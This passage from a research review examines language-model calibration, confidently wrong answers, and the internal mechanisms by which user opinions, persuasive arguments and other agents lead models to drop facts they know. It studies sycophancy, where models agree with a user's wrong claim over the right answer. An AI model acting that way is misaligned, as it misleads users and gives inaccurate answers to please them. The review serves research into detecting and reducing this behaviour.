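| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 | 8.0% | 9% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20.4% | 65.4% | 0.612 | 0.165 | 4.1% | 9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 | 6.2% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 44.6% | 0.799 | 0.367 | 4.7% | 28% |
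| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 44.0% | 0.810 | 0.361 | 4.4% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% | 45.6% | 0.799 | 0.367 | 5.6% | 29% |

These numbers don't support the conclusion. Chhikara measures harm as the share of changed answers that went from right to wrong rather than from wrong to right. GPT-4o has the highest share, but GPT-4-turbo, another large model, has the lowest. The measure also makes weak models look better, because they start with few right answers to lose and many wrong ones to correct. The two large models lost about 9% of the answers they originally got right, while the others lost 28–30%.

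This doesn't prove that small models are more distractible either. A model that gets only 5% of questions right probably guessed some of those answers, and it might get those questions wrong if asked again, even without options. To separate distraction from luck, researchers would have to repeat the questions without options and count how many right answers became wrong.

More recent models are still imperfectly calibrated. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely their answers to 750 TriviaQA questions were to be correct. GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.194 and an AUROC of 0.606, and Claude had an ECE of 0.077 and an AUROC of 0.703. Kale didn't add wrong options to the questions, so these results don't test the claim about distraction.

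### Confident errors on facts the model knows

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that models make confidently on facts they know. They collected these errors with the same six-answer test and prompt changes as WACK. For each error, they measured the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy.

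To decide what counts as confident, they chose the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{t}\big(\text{wrong answers above } t \;+\; \text{right answers below } t\big)$$

They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes the estimate conservative. With the natural proportions, where errors on known facts are rare, the threshold was lower and more errors counted as confident.

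Confidence exceeded the threshold in 10–40% of the errors. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues repeated the analysis with 56 prompts that resemble ordinary requests and found a range of 9–43%. The share depends heavily on how confidence is measured. For Mistral on Natural Questions, 40% of the errors were confident by token probability but 20% by semantic entropy. Since Mistral got about 9% of its known facts wrong under prompts like ordinary requests, it was confidently wrong on roughly 2–4% of them.

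Training a model to follow instructions seems to raise its confidence in wrong answers. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a token probability of at least 0.5, while a similar share of the instruction-tuned version's errors reached at least 0.9. In the only comparison of model sizes, Gemma 27B was as confident in its errors as Gemma 9B, or slightly more so.

If the confidence of right and wrong answers overlaps, some errors will lie above any threshold, so confident errors aren't surprising in themselves. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether the same errors were confident under two different prompts. For Llama on TriviaQA, 27% of the errors that were confident under either prompt were confident under both. The overlap between random sets of errors of the same size was under 4%.

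Some of the confident errors, though not random noise, might be mistakes in the scoring. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it didn't match the reference text, and a model that gives a correct answer in different words may well be confident under every prompt. When Simhi and colleagues checked 40 supposed errors by hand for *HACK*, they found one that was essentially correct. That is a small share, but it could be larger among the confident errors. For *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, they had applied strict filters that removed 10–45% of the apparent errors, including near-synonyms of the right answer, and confident errors remained.

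These confident errors are evidence against the explanation that models get known facts wrong because they learned them only weakly. A small disturbance to a weakly learned fact would usually produce a low-confidence error. In the earlier case, the right answer leads its only rival by one logit. The rival needs a lead of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ logits to reach a probability of 0.9, so the new prompt must shift the difference by 3.2 logits. But we can't tell from an error's confidence what drew the model to the wrong answer.

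Confident errors are also hard to prevent by having a model abstain when it is unsure. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues found that methods based on certainty caught many errors overall, but far fewer of those a model made confidently about facts it knew.

### "Delusions", with no test of knowledge

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) also studied confident errors in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, but they didn't check whether the model knew the right answer. They call a wrong answer a delusion if the model's confidence in it is higher than its average confidence in right answers on the same dataset. The next table shows the percentage of errors on TriviaQA that were delusions.

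| Measure of confidence | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 20.8% | 23.4% | 31.7% |
| Agreement across samples | 32.1% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| P(True) | 48.6% | 71.9% | 42.5% |
| Percentage reported along with the answer | 77.8% | 29.8% | 91.8% |
| Percentage reported in a separate step | 76.7% | 28.1% | 92.0% |

Within each column, the share of delusions can vary more than fivefold with the measure, although the model and its wrong answers are the same. The threshold is probably part of the reason. Suppose a model reports 100% confidence in nine out of ten right answers and 80% in the tenth. The threshold is the average, 98%, so every wrong answer reported at 100% counts as a delusion, even though this model usually reports 100%. Averaging several measures lowered some of the highest figures. For Qwen2.5 72B, combining P(True) with agreement reduced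 the share from 71.9% to 33.5%.

Xu and colleagues found that models stuck to delusions significantly more often than to other errors. They showed each model its previous answer and asked it to reflect, then either correct the answer or reply "I insist." The models were also less likely to decline questions that had produced delusions when the prompt allowed "I don't know." Under the most cautious of six prompts, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 40% of these questions and 70% of those that had produced other errors.

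This shows that answers with high confidence scores are more likely to persist, but not that delusions have a different cause. The cautious prompt told the model to refuse if it had the slightest doubt, so a model that followed it would keep its most confident answers, right or wrong.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues provides better evidence about causes. They trained a model on questions about fictional entities, which it couldn't have learned about before, and replaced some of the right answers with wrong ones. When the wrong answers to a question were mostly the same, delusions became more common as the proportion of bad data rose. When the wrong answers varied, delusions increased more slowly, and in some conditions they declined. A model seems to become confident in a falsehood when its training data repeats that falsehood consistently, as with a popular misconception.

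Delusions also appeared when all the training answers were correct. On average, the training data contained 27 similar questions with the same answer as each delusion, which suggests that the model had carried the answer over from them. Removing the similar questions and retraining lowered delusions from 9.9% to 3.8% of errors. But this removed about 22% of the dataset, so the remaining questions may have been easier to learn.

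These experiments suggest that associations and repeated falsehoods can produce confident errors. They do not show whether a model with no relevant association would be less confident.

### Ignorance may make temptation easier

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, propose that models are more suggestible when they have learned little about a topic. A model that has learned nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might report 60% confidence that Kang was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% confidence that he was born in 1990. The two claims can't both be true, but the model has no stored fact that contradicts either one, and the claim's presence in the prompt may itself raise the model's confidence in it.

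To test this, the researchers asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The model generated ten candidate answers to each question, and the researchers measured its P(True) for each answer separately. They then reduced the weight of answers that overlapped in meaning and added up the ten values. If the model's judgements were consistent, the sum would be at most about 1, because only one of several incompatible answers can be true.

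Different explanations of error predict different sums. If errors came from recognised ignorance, the model would reject most candidate answers, and the sum would be lower on questions it got wrong than on questions it got right. If they came from a firm misconception, the model would accept one answer and reject the rest, as it does when it is right, so the sums would be similar. If they came from suggestibility, the model would accept several incompatible answers, and the sum would be higher on questions it got wrong.

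The mean and median sums were both higher on the questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong. The sum was very large for some of these questions but near zero for others, which suggests that the model sometimes detected its own ignorance. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found the same trend on SimpleQA and in generated biographies. If they are right about the cause, models are more likely to make tempting mistakes when they lack the relevant knowledge, so the two kinds of mistake will often occur together.

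However, the study used wrong answers as a proxy for ignorance, which allows another explanation. The model may have stored the right answer but given a tempting wrong one. If both are among the ten candidates, the model may accept both, which would raise the sum. Right answers are an imperfect sign of knowledge too, because some are educated guesses. This may be why the sum often exceeded 1 on questions the model answered correctly. A stronger test would compare the sums for facts the model has encoded with the sums for facts it hasn't.

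Whatever the cause, the inconsistency is useful for correcting overconfidence. Wang and Stengel-Eskin divide the model's confidence in its answer by the sum, if the sum is greater than 1:

$$f_{\text{corrected}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\ \sum_{c} f(c)\right)}$$

If a model gives two candidate birth years 60% confidence each, the total is 1.2, and dividing by it lowers each confidence to 50%. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, this correction lowered ECE from 0.547 to 0.164, and averaging the result with agreement across samples lowered it further, to 0.089. AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.786. The probability GPT-4.1 assigned to the whole answer had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.800, without using distractors. GPT-4.1's output probabilities therefore contained more information about its errors than its judgement of its own answers did.

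Another method tests how easily a distractor changes the model's answer. In *CaliDist*, Jawad and Caragea (2026) use classification tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. After the model chooses a label, they ask again with a distractor that favours a different one. Some distractors are assertions ("Wikipedia claims the answer is ..."), some are questions that suggest the other label, and some are misleading phrases inserted into the text being classified.

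Let $p$ be the original confidence in label $\hat{y}$, and let $\tilde{y}_j$ and $p_j$ be the label and confidence after distractor $j$ of $k$. The method calculates how often the answer changes ($\mu$, weighted by confidence), how far the average confidence moves ($\delta$), and a reliability score $\lambda$:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}[\tilde{y}_j \neq \hat{y}]\,p_j, \qquad \delta = \Big|\,p - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j\Big|, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta}$$

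A tiny constant in the last denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose a model starts at 90% confidence. One distractor makes it switch labels with 80% confidence, and another leaves the label unchanged but lowers its confidence to 70%. Then $\mu = 0.4$, $\delta = 0.15$ and $\lambda = 4$. If neither distractor had changed the label and the average confidence had moved by only one percentage point, $\lambda$ would have been 100. The method then rescales the score, converts it into a number between 0 and 1 using a curve fitted to 200 held-out examples, and multiplies the original confidence by that number.

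Across seven benchmarks and six models, the method reduced average ECE from 23% to 7%. The multiplier can only lower confidence, and these models were mostly overconfident, so part of the gain might come from lowering confidence for all answers. But the method also improved AUROC, which rose from 0.70 to 0.78 for Qwen3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. A model's tendency to change its answer therefore gives some information about which answers are wrong.

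Jawad and Caragea's correction had almost no benefit when they applied it to the confidence that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash reported in words. GPT-4o-mini's average ECE was 11.9% before the correction and between 10.9% and 12.2% after it, depending on the style of distractor. When confidence was measured from token probabilities instead, the correction reduced GPT-4o-mini's ECE from 20.6% to between 2.8% and 4.1%.

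Jawad and Caragea interpret changed answers as signs of missing knowledge and shifts in confidence as signs of faulty reasoning, but they didn't test what the models knew. A model might switch labels because it doesn't know which one is right or because it only weakly favors the right one. A model with a firm misconception may keep its wrong answer whatever the distractor is, and the method would then leave its confidence high.

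### Confident guesses without knowledge

Kale compared confidence across types of error more directly. Two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 into three groups, with very high agreement (kappa = 0.92). The models were most confident when their answers contained invented facts, averaging 84% before answering and 76% after. They were less confident in errors due to gaps in knowledge and least confident in errors of reasoning. The change in confidence after answering did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.366).

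The difference in confidence between invented facts and gaps in knowledge is partly a result of the definitions. The annotators labelled an error "hallucinated knowledge" if the model confidently made something up, and a "knowledge gap" if it lacked the information or openly hedged. Hedged answers are likely to come with lower confidence, so the categories would differ even if the causes were the same. The labels also don't correspond to tempting and ignorant mistakes. If a model invented a birthplace for Brenda Johnston and sounded sure, the error would be labelled hallucinated knowledge, though it clearly comes from ignorance.

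There is good evidence that models often report high confidence even when they don't know the answer. In Chhikara's study, Llama 3 8B got only 4.8% of the unaided questions right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.810, so its average confidence must have been around 85%. An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have stored the answers to most of these obscure questions, though some of its errors were probably failures to recall facts it had stored.

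Newer models show a milder version of the same problem. For Kale's study, native speakers of Marathi, an Indian language, used Marathi news sources to write 201 questions about local events. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE after answering was 0.255 on these questions and 0.077 on TriviaQA in English. Translating TriviaQA into Marathi raised its ECE by only 0.045, so language probably wasn't the main reason for the gap. Kale notes that the local questions also differ from TriviaQA in other ways, but the result is what we would expect if the model's confidence didn't fall enough to reflect its lack of knowledge.

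Confidence is a poor way to tell the two kinds of mistake apart, because a model can be confident without knowing the answer, and in *HACK* most errors on known facts fell below the threshold for confidence. Simhi and colleagues call a confident error on an unknown fact an "uninformed guess", but they measured how common confident errors are only for known facts. Their results therefore can't show whether having the right answer stored makes a model's errors more or less confident.

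Even that comparison would group errors by whether the model knew the fact, not by whether the wrong answer was tempting. Gemma's "BMW" answer about the Volvo B58 was confident and probably tempting, but it would almost certainly count as an error on an unknown fact.

A model can make either kind of mistake with high or low confidence, so researchers can find pairs of tempting and ignorant mistakes made with equal confidence. They need these pairs to rule out confidence as the explanation for any difference in mechanism that they seem to find.

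## Does a misled model work out the right answer first?

A model that gives a tempting wrong answer may have favoured the right one in its middle layers before switching, or it may never have favoured the right one. The final answer and the model's confidence in it can be the same in both cases, so researchers have to look at how the answer forms. When a user states a wrong opinion, the evidence suggests that the model usually never favours the right answer. There is better evidence that the model switches from right to wrong when the prompt contains false examples, and in some cases when it fails to recall a known fact.

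### Reading the answer layer by layer

The usual tool is the logit lens. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at the prompt's final position after layer $\ell$, the lens computes

$$p^{\ell} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(x^{\ell})\big),$$

where Norm is the model's final rescaling step and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a state into logits. After the last layer, $p^{\ell}$ is the model's actual output. Before that, it gives the probabilities the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing.

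Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and adds, "I'm fairly sure it's Lyon." The table gives invented logits for two models that both answer Lyon.

| After layer | Overtaken: Paris | Overtaken: Lyon | Never leads: Paris | Never leads: Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 24 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 32 | 8 | 11 | 5 | 8 |

With only these two cities as options, both models end by giving Lyon a probability of 95%. But after layer 16, the lens gives Paris 88% in the model where Lyon later overtakes it and 27% in the other. Paris's score rises at every step in both models, so a lost lead doesn't prove that later layers suppressed the right answer, because Lyon's score may just have risen faster.

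Most studies average such curves over hundreds of questions, which can hide differences between them. If the right answer leads strongly on half the questions and trails equally strongly on the other half, the average shows no lead.

### False examples in the prompt

The best-known evidence that a wrong answer can overtake a right one comes from older models. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave 11 models up to 40 solved examples of a classification task, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, followed by a new item. In the misleading version, they swapped the labels consistently, so that every positive sentence had the label "negative". The false examples steered the models towards particular wrong answers rather than just confusing them. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the wrong label that the examples implied about twice as often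 after 40 false examples as it did with none.

In the early layers, the logit lens gave similar accuracy whether the examples were true or false. The two accuracies then diverged sharply at what Halawi and colleagues call a critical layer, which in GPT-J lay between layers 13 and 14 for nearly every dataset. After that, accuracy with false examples fell, so stopping the model early gave better answers than running every layer. The table shows average accuracy over 14 datasets, adjusted for each model's bias towards particular labels.

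| Model | True examples, whole model | False examples, whole model | False examples, late layers removed | False examples, only late attention heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 65.5% | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% |
| GPT2-XL | 54.2% | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| GPT-NeoX | 61.7% | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% |

The gain from removing the late layers is clear in GPT-J, smaller in GPT2-XL and within the margin of error in GPT-NeoX. In GPT-J, false examples lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points, and removing the late layers recovered only 10 of them. On balance, a little over a third of the lost answers were right at layer 16 and wrong at the end. The rest were already wrong at layer 16.

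Removing GPT-J's late MLP layers alone barely helped (38.0%), so Halawi and colleagues searched the attention heads for "false induction heads", which attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and make the model more likely to repeat them. In a toy task that labelled vegetables as "sport", one such head responded to "beet" by attending to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". The researchers chose five heads in GPT-J using the toy task alone and set their output to zero. Across the 14 real datasets, this narrowed the gap between true and false examples by 38.9% on average, with little loss when the examples were true. Removing five random heads had almost no benefit.

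This is good causal evidence that a few attention heads copy false labels late in the network. It may not apply to a single tempting wrong answer, because the model here was misled by a pattern across dozens of examples. Stopping at the critical layer also improved accuracy on most datasets when the example labels were correct, so some of the benefit did not depend on the labels being false.

### A user's wrong opinion

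Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models of about 7 billion parameters on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. They added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option. The models agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These figures include questions the models would have got wrong anyway, so they overstate how often an opinion displaced a known fact.

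To follow the answer through the layers, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to get a logit for each of the four options. They then rescaled the logits at each layer. If $s_x$ is the logit of option $x$, and $s_{\text{low}}$ and $s_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest of the four, the option's score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{s_x - s_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}}}.$$

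A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The highest-scoring option always gets 1 and the lowest always gets 0, however small the gap between them, so early differences may mean very little.

In Llama-3.1-8B, neither the right answer nor the user's answer had a clear advantage in the first ten layers. Around layers 16 to 19, the right answer pulled ahead if the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's answer pulled ahead if it did. These curves fit better with the misled model never having favored the right answer than with it reaching that answer and then replacing it. Wang and colleagues write that the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer" when the user gives an opinion, although their title describes truth as being "overridden", which suggests that the model had reached the right answer first. Because the curves are averages, the right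 answer may still have led for a few layers on some questions.

Wang and colleagues also used activation patching. When they copied a state from a run without an opinion into a run with one, Llama's agreement with the wrong opinion fell by 36%. Patching in the opposite direction raised agreement to 47%. But they patched layer 32, Llama's last. By then the answer is almost complete, so the experiment can't show when the opinion took effect or whether Llama had a right answer before that.

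### Where the opinion enters

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, used a better control to answer the question of timing. They took science, medicine and engineering questions from MMLU and kept only those the model knew, meaning that it answered correctly without help and still chose the right content whenever they swapped the letters or texts of the options. Stating a wrong opinion changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer on 32.8% of these questions, and the researchers studied those cases. This design nearly holds knowledge fixed while adding a distractor, although the model may have known the facts in those cases less firmly than the others.

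In one example, the right answer was (D) Helium, but the model switched to (B) Hydrogen when the user suggested it. For the control, Chen and colleagues removed the user's opinion and swapped the two letters, making helium option B. The model again switched from D to B, this time correctly. Comparing the two cases separates the effect of the opinion from the ordinary process of selecting an answer.

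The logit lens gave each option a probability near 25% up to layer 16. After that, the probability of the right answer rose sharply if the user gave no opinion, and the probability of the user's answer rose sharply if they gave one. The right answer's probability never rose first and then fell.

The researchers then patched the state at the final position, one layer at a time, from the plain run into each of the other two. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the plain run's answer minus the logit of the answer that replaced it. The recovery at layer $\ell$ is

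$$\bar{\Delta}(\ell) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}},$$

where "target" is the run that receives the patch, so 1 means full recovery. This kind of patch can undo only what has already reached the final position, because later layers still read the rest of the altered prompt.

In the letter-swap control, recovery stayed near zero through layer 16 and jumped at layer 17, which matches the logit lens results. With the opinion, recovery began to rise around layer 12, so the opinion had reached the final position several layers before the lens could detect any answer there.

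Chen and colleagues traced the two steps to different attention heads. The "opinion heads", in layer 16 or earlier, affected the answer only when the prompt contained an opinion. The "answer retrieval heads", in later layers, affected it with or without one, and a head with a strong effect in prompts with an opinion usually had a strong effect in those without (a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.26 for the opinion heads). Probes on the opinion heads' output could identify the option the user had named, but were much worse at identifying the right one. Probes on the retrieval heads' output could identify whichever answer the model was about to give.

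The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's answer more than the answer itself. Moving an opinion head's output into an unrelated trivia question raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about one-fifth as much as moving a retrieval head's output did. This makes sense if later layers have to look up the answer in the prompt, because the unrelated question doesn't contain it.

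Patching the four strongest of these heads in Llama reduced sycophantic answers from 100% of the selected cases to 13.5%. Setting a single head's output to zero raised accuracy by up to 44 percentage points when an opinion was present, and lowered it by at most 6 points when there was none. In Mistral and Gemma, sycophancy depended on more heads.

Eight of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same when the questions were open-ended, when the user objected after the model had answered, and when the user described an answer without using any of its words. In the last case, the user might call hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element", so copying a word from the prompt can't explain that result.

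This is strong evidence that one kind of tempting mistake involves components that a correct answer hardly needs. But the sycophantic answer then passes through the same retrieval heads as a correct one. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether disabling the opinion heads leaves ignorant mistakes unchanged, as it must if the two kinds of mistake come from separate components.

### "Are you sure?"

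A user can also pressure a model without suggesting an answer. After a model answered correctly, Chen and colleagues replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama changed its answer on 38.6% of the questions it had answered correctly, Mistral on 10.7% and Gemma on 0.8%. Gemma changed too few answers for them to study its heads.

In Llama, only four of the ten strongest early heads were the same when the user expressed general doubt as when the user proposed a specific alternative. Some of the others pushed the model towards the wrong answer after general doubt, but away from it when the user proposed an alternative. Probes showed that several of these heads strongly encoded the original correct answer after the user's objection. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress this answer so that another can replace it.

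Here the model did work out the right answer first, because it had already written it in the conversation. That makes the probe result harder to interpret, since the heads may encode the right answer only because it appears in the text. Patching shows that the heads contribute to the change of answer, but the evidence that they do so by suppression is less direct than the evidence for what opinion heads do.

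### Persuasive passages and other agents

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested four models with longer arguments for a wrong option, using questions that all four could answer without the argument. Most of the effect came from a few attention heads in the middle layers. In Llama 3, the most important was head 24 of layer 17. Before this head, the main patterns in the model's state barely distinguished the four options, but after it the states formed a separate cluster for each option. Successful persuasion moved the state directly from the right option's cluster to the wrong one's, with no gradual loss of confidence.

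The head copies whichever option it attends to. Restoring only its original attention pattern raised the right answer's probability by 42 percentage points, while restoring its whole output raised it by 47. Earlier heads respond to keywords in the argument and change the representations of the options, which redirects the later head's attention. Chen and colleagues' opinion heads have a similar role in the simpler case of a one-sentence opinion.

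However, the right answer may still be represented elsewhere in the model when the logit lens doesn't show it at the final position. Just before the key heads act, probes could distinguish the right option's tokens from those of the option that the argument promoted. Sun and colleagues used this difference to train a small correction to the heads' attention, which raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of the gain might come from learning to avoid any option that the text promotes, which requires no knowledge of the right answer.

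Shen, Yuan and colleagues (*Truth or Sophistry?*, 2026) used a lens on two cases in which fallacious arguments misled Llama-3.1-8B. In one, the model changed its answer for the most abundant element in the Earth's crust from oxygen to silicon. The top tokens were unrelated to the answer until about layer 19, then were words like "None" and "neither" until about layer 25, and finally were the wrong answer. Shen and colleagues interpret the middle stage as a conflict between the model's knowledge and the argument, though two examples are too few to establish that. They do not describe a stage in either case where the right answer was the top token.

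The pressure can also come from other language models. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 400 humanities questions on which it normally gave the right option a probability above 80%. They then added arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. Llama switched to that answer 75.75% of the time, compared with 44% when a user insisted on it. When the arguments were anonymous, removing the line that announced a consensus reduced the rate from 81% to 35.75%.

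The timing closely matches Chen and colleagues' results. Patching the final position at layers 10 to 12 did nothing, recovery began at layer 14, and patching at layer 18 or later restored 96.8% of the lost probability. The logit lens showed the wrong answer first taking a sustained lead at layer 17, the same layer where Chen and colleagues could first detect any answer. Attention accounted for the effect, and the MLP layers made no measurable difference.

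Kumarappan and Mujoo argue that pressure suppresses the model's normal reasoning rather than activating a special circuit for sycophancy. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an internal state into many separate features, and reset the 100 features that had changed most under pressure. The wrong answer's probability fell by 21.9 percentage points, and most of the effect came from restoring features that pressure had weakened. But the right answer gained only 3.5 points, because most of the probability went to the other two wrong options. If the model had still held an intact right answer under pressure, that answer should have gained more. They reset the features at layer 19, after the answer had formed, so the experiment doesn't rule out a separate opinion signal in earlier layers.

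Kumarappan and Mujoo found that base models gave in at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions in 10 of 12 comparisons. Base models have not been trained on human feedback, which can reward models for pleasing people and to which many researchers attribute sycophancy. Chen and colleagues found seven of Llama's ten strongest opinion heads in the base model too, though instruction tuning more than doubled the ten heads' average effect. These results are compatible because Kumarappan and Mujoo measured how often models gave in, while Chen and colleagues measured how strongly the heads acted when a model did.

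### When the model reasons before answering

All of these experiments examine only the step just before the model answers. A model that reasons in text first has more time to reach the right answer and then abandon it. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in six models, all now old.

Reasoning usually reduced sycophancy. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question the model had originally got right, reasoning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate of agreement from 51% to 25% and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 38% to 8%, but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 8% to 17%. In 23 of the 24 comparisons, the models were more likely to accept a suggestion if their original answer had been wrong. This is consistent with Wang and Stengel-Eskin's proposal that ignorance makes a model more suggestible.

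Feng and colleagues divided each piece of reasoning into ten parts and, at each point, compared the score of the model's original answer with that of the suggested one. When the model resisted the suggestion when answering directly but accepted it after reasoning, its preference shifted gradually from the original answer to the suggested one. This resembles the overtaken pattern, except that the change happens over many words instead of within one pass through the layers.

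Some of this follows from how the researchers grouped the cases by the answers given with and without reasoning, which largely determines where each curve starts and ends. The "original answer" was the model's answer without a suggestion, and could itself be wrong. But the written reasoning gives some independent support. On questions with a correct answer, the most common flaw in sycophantic reasoning was inconsistency. The text supported another answer, or none, and then abruptly concluded in favour of the suggestion.

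### When nothing in the prompt misleads the model

A model can also fail to give a fact it knows even when the prompt contains no opinion or argument. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) looked for facts that Llama-2-7B-chat got right under one wording and wrong under another. For example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". But when asked what Barrow's professional field was, it replied that this was not clear from the biographical information provided.

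The researchers compared three curves for each fact: the right answer when the model succeeded, the right answer when it failed, and the wrong answer when it failed. For each type of fact, they found the layer before the output at which the token most often ranked first. On average, the right answer ranked first at that layer in 78% of successes but only 31% of failures. By the same method, it ranked in the top five in 57% of failures, so it often ranked high without ranking first. In some failures, it rose as usual around layer 20, but later layers suppressed it.

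Jiang and colleagues found that in these failures, the late MLP layers lowered the right answer's score and raised the wrong answer's. Under social pressure, by contrast, attention accounted for nearly all of the effect, so recall failures and sycophantic errors might have different causes. But the studies used different models and methods, and only about half of roughly 200 sampled failures named a wrong entity. The other answers were irrelevant or noncommittal, like the one about Barrow, and in those cases there may have been no tempting alternative.

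The study also had no group of facts that the model had never learned. The right answer's curve could stay low throughout either because the model never learned the fact or because it failed to retrieve it. A flat curve is therefore poor evidence of ignorance, though a clear temporary lead for the right answer would be good evidence that the model knows the fact.

Later work doesn't fill this gap. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) compares the curves of right and wrong multiple-choice answers, so it groups tempting mistakes with ignorant ones. *TriLens* (2026) applies the logit lens separately to the output of attention and MLP layers. It reports that uncertainty often falls steadily with depth when the text is correct, but is more likely to rise again partway when the text is false. Its proposed explanation, that the MLP layers retrieve the true answer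 while the context forces a false one, can apply only if the model stores the true answer. Cheang and colleagues compare two kinds of hallucination in the same models, but sort them by how strongly the answer depends on the subject, not by whether the model stores the right answer.

A direct test would start with facts already classified as encoded or not encoded, for example with Calderon and colleagues' method. It would then compare the curves for tempting and ignorant mistakes made with equal confidence.

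### What the lens leaves out

The logit lens detects only information that is already in the format the model uses for output. In Chen and colleagues' results, the user's opinion was influencing the final position from about layer 12, while the lens still showed four equally likely options. A right answer could also be present in a form the lens doesn't detect. Strictly, the researchers found only that the right answer never takes the lead in output format at the position they examined.

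Halawi and colleagues point out that an answer the lens finds lies along a direction the model uses to produce its output. Probes can also detect information in other formats, though the model may never use it.

The tuned lens is a compromise between the two. It adds a correction for each layer before the usual conversion:

$$p^{\ell}_{\text{tuned}} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(A_{\ell}\,x^{\ell} + b_{\ell})\big)$$

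Researchers train the matrix $A_{\ell}$ and the vector $b_{\ell}$ on general text. They aim to make the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final output (*LLM Microscope*, 2025). According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), this gives better-calibrated predictions for intermediate layers than the plain logit lens.

The choice of lens can change when an answer seems to appear. Jiang and colleagues found the wrong answer only in the last two layers with the plain lens, but from the beginning with the tuned lens. They took this as a sign that the model starts guessing early. But some wrong answers may have begun with a common word, such as "not" in the reply about Barrow, which a lens trained on ordinary text would predict from the first layer. The tuned lens can also miss a right answer that later layers reject, because it is trained to predict the model's final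 output and a rejected answer helps little with that.

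## How does text in the prompt displace a fact the model knows?

A false statement in the prompt displaces a fact mainly by raising the score of the wrong answer. Attention heads copy that answer to the position where the model makes its prediction, and its score rises above that of the right answer. In older models, researchers traced this copying to a few heads, but what those heads do depends on the model, the topic and the wording. Irrelevant text can cause errors without suggesting another answer, in which case the right answer's own score seems to fall.

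### What a single head adds

Direct logit attribution measures how much one component adds to a token's logit. If attention head $h$ adds the vector $o_h$ at the last position, and $u_t$ is the output matrix's column for token $t$, then

$$\text{DLA}_h(t) = o_h \cdot u_t, \qquad o_h = \sum_p \alpha_p\, w_p.$$

Here $\alpha_p$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to position $p$, and $w_p$ is what the head would add if it attended only to that position. Researchers can therefore trace a head's contribution to particular words in the prompt.

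Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The table gives made-up contributions from three heads to the answers London and Warsaw, assuming the rest of the model contributes equally to both.

| Head | Adds to Warsaw | Adds to London |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls facts about Poland | +3.0 | +0.5 |
| Copies the city in the prompt | 0.0 | +4.0 |
| Suppresses copied words | −0.5 | −1.5 |
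| Total | 2.5 | 3.0 |

London leads by 0.5, which gives it a probability of 62% if these are the only options. Doubling the output of the suppressing head changes the totals to 2.0 for Warsaw and 1.5 for London. Warsaw now has the higher score, even though its score has fallen, so a head can make the right answer more likely without adding to that answer's score.

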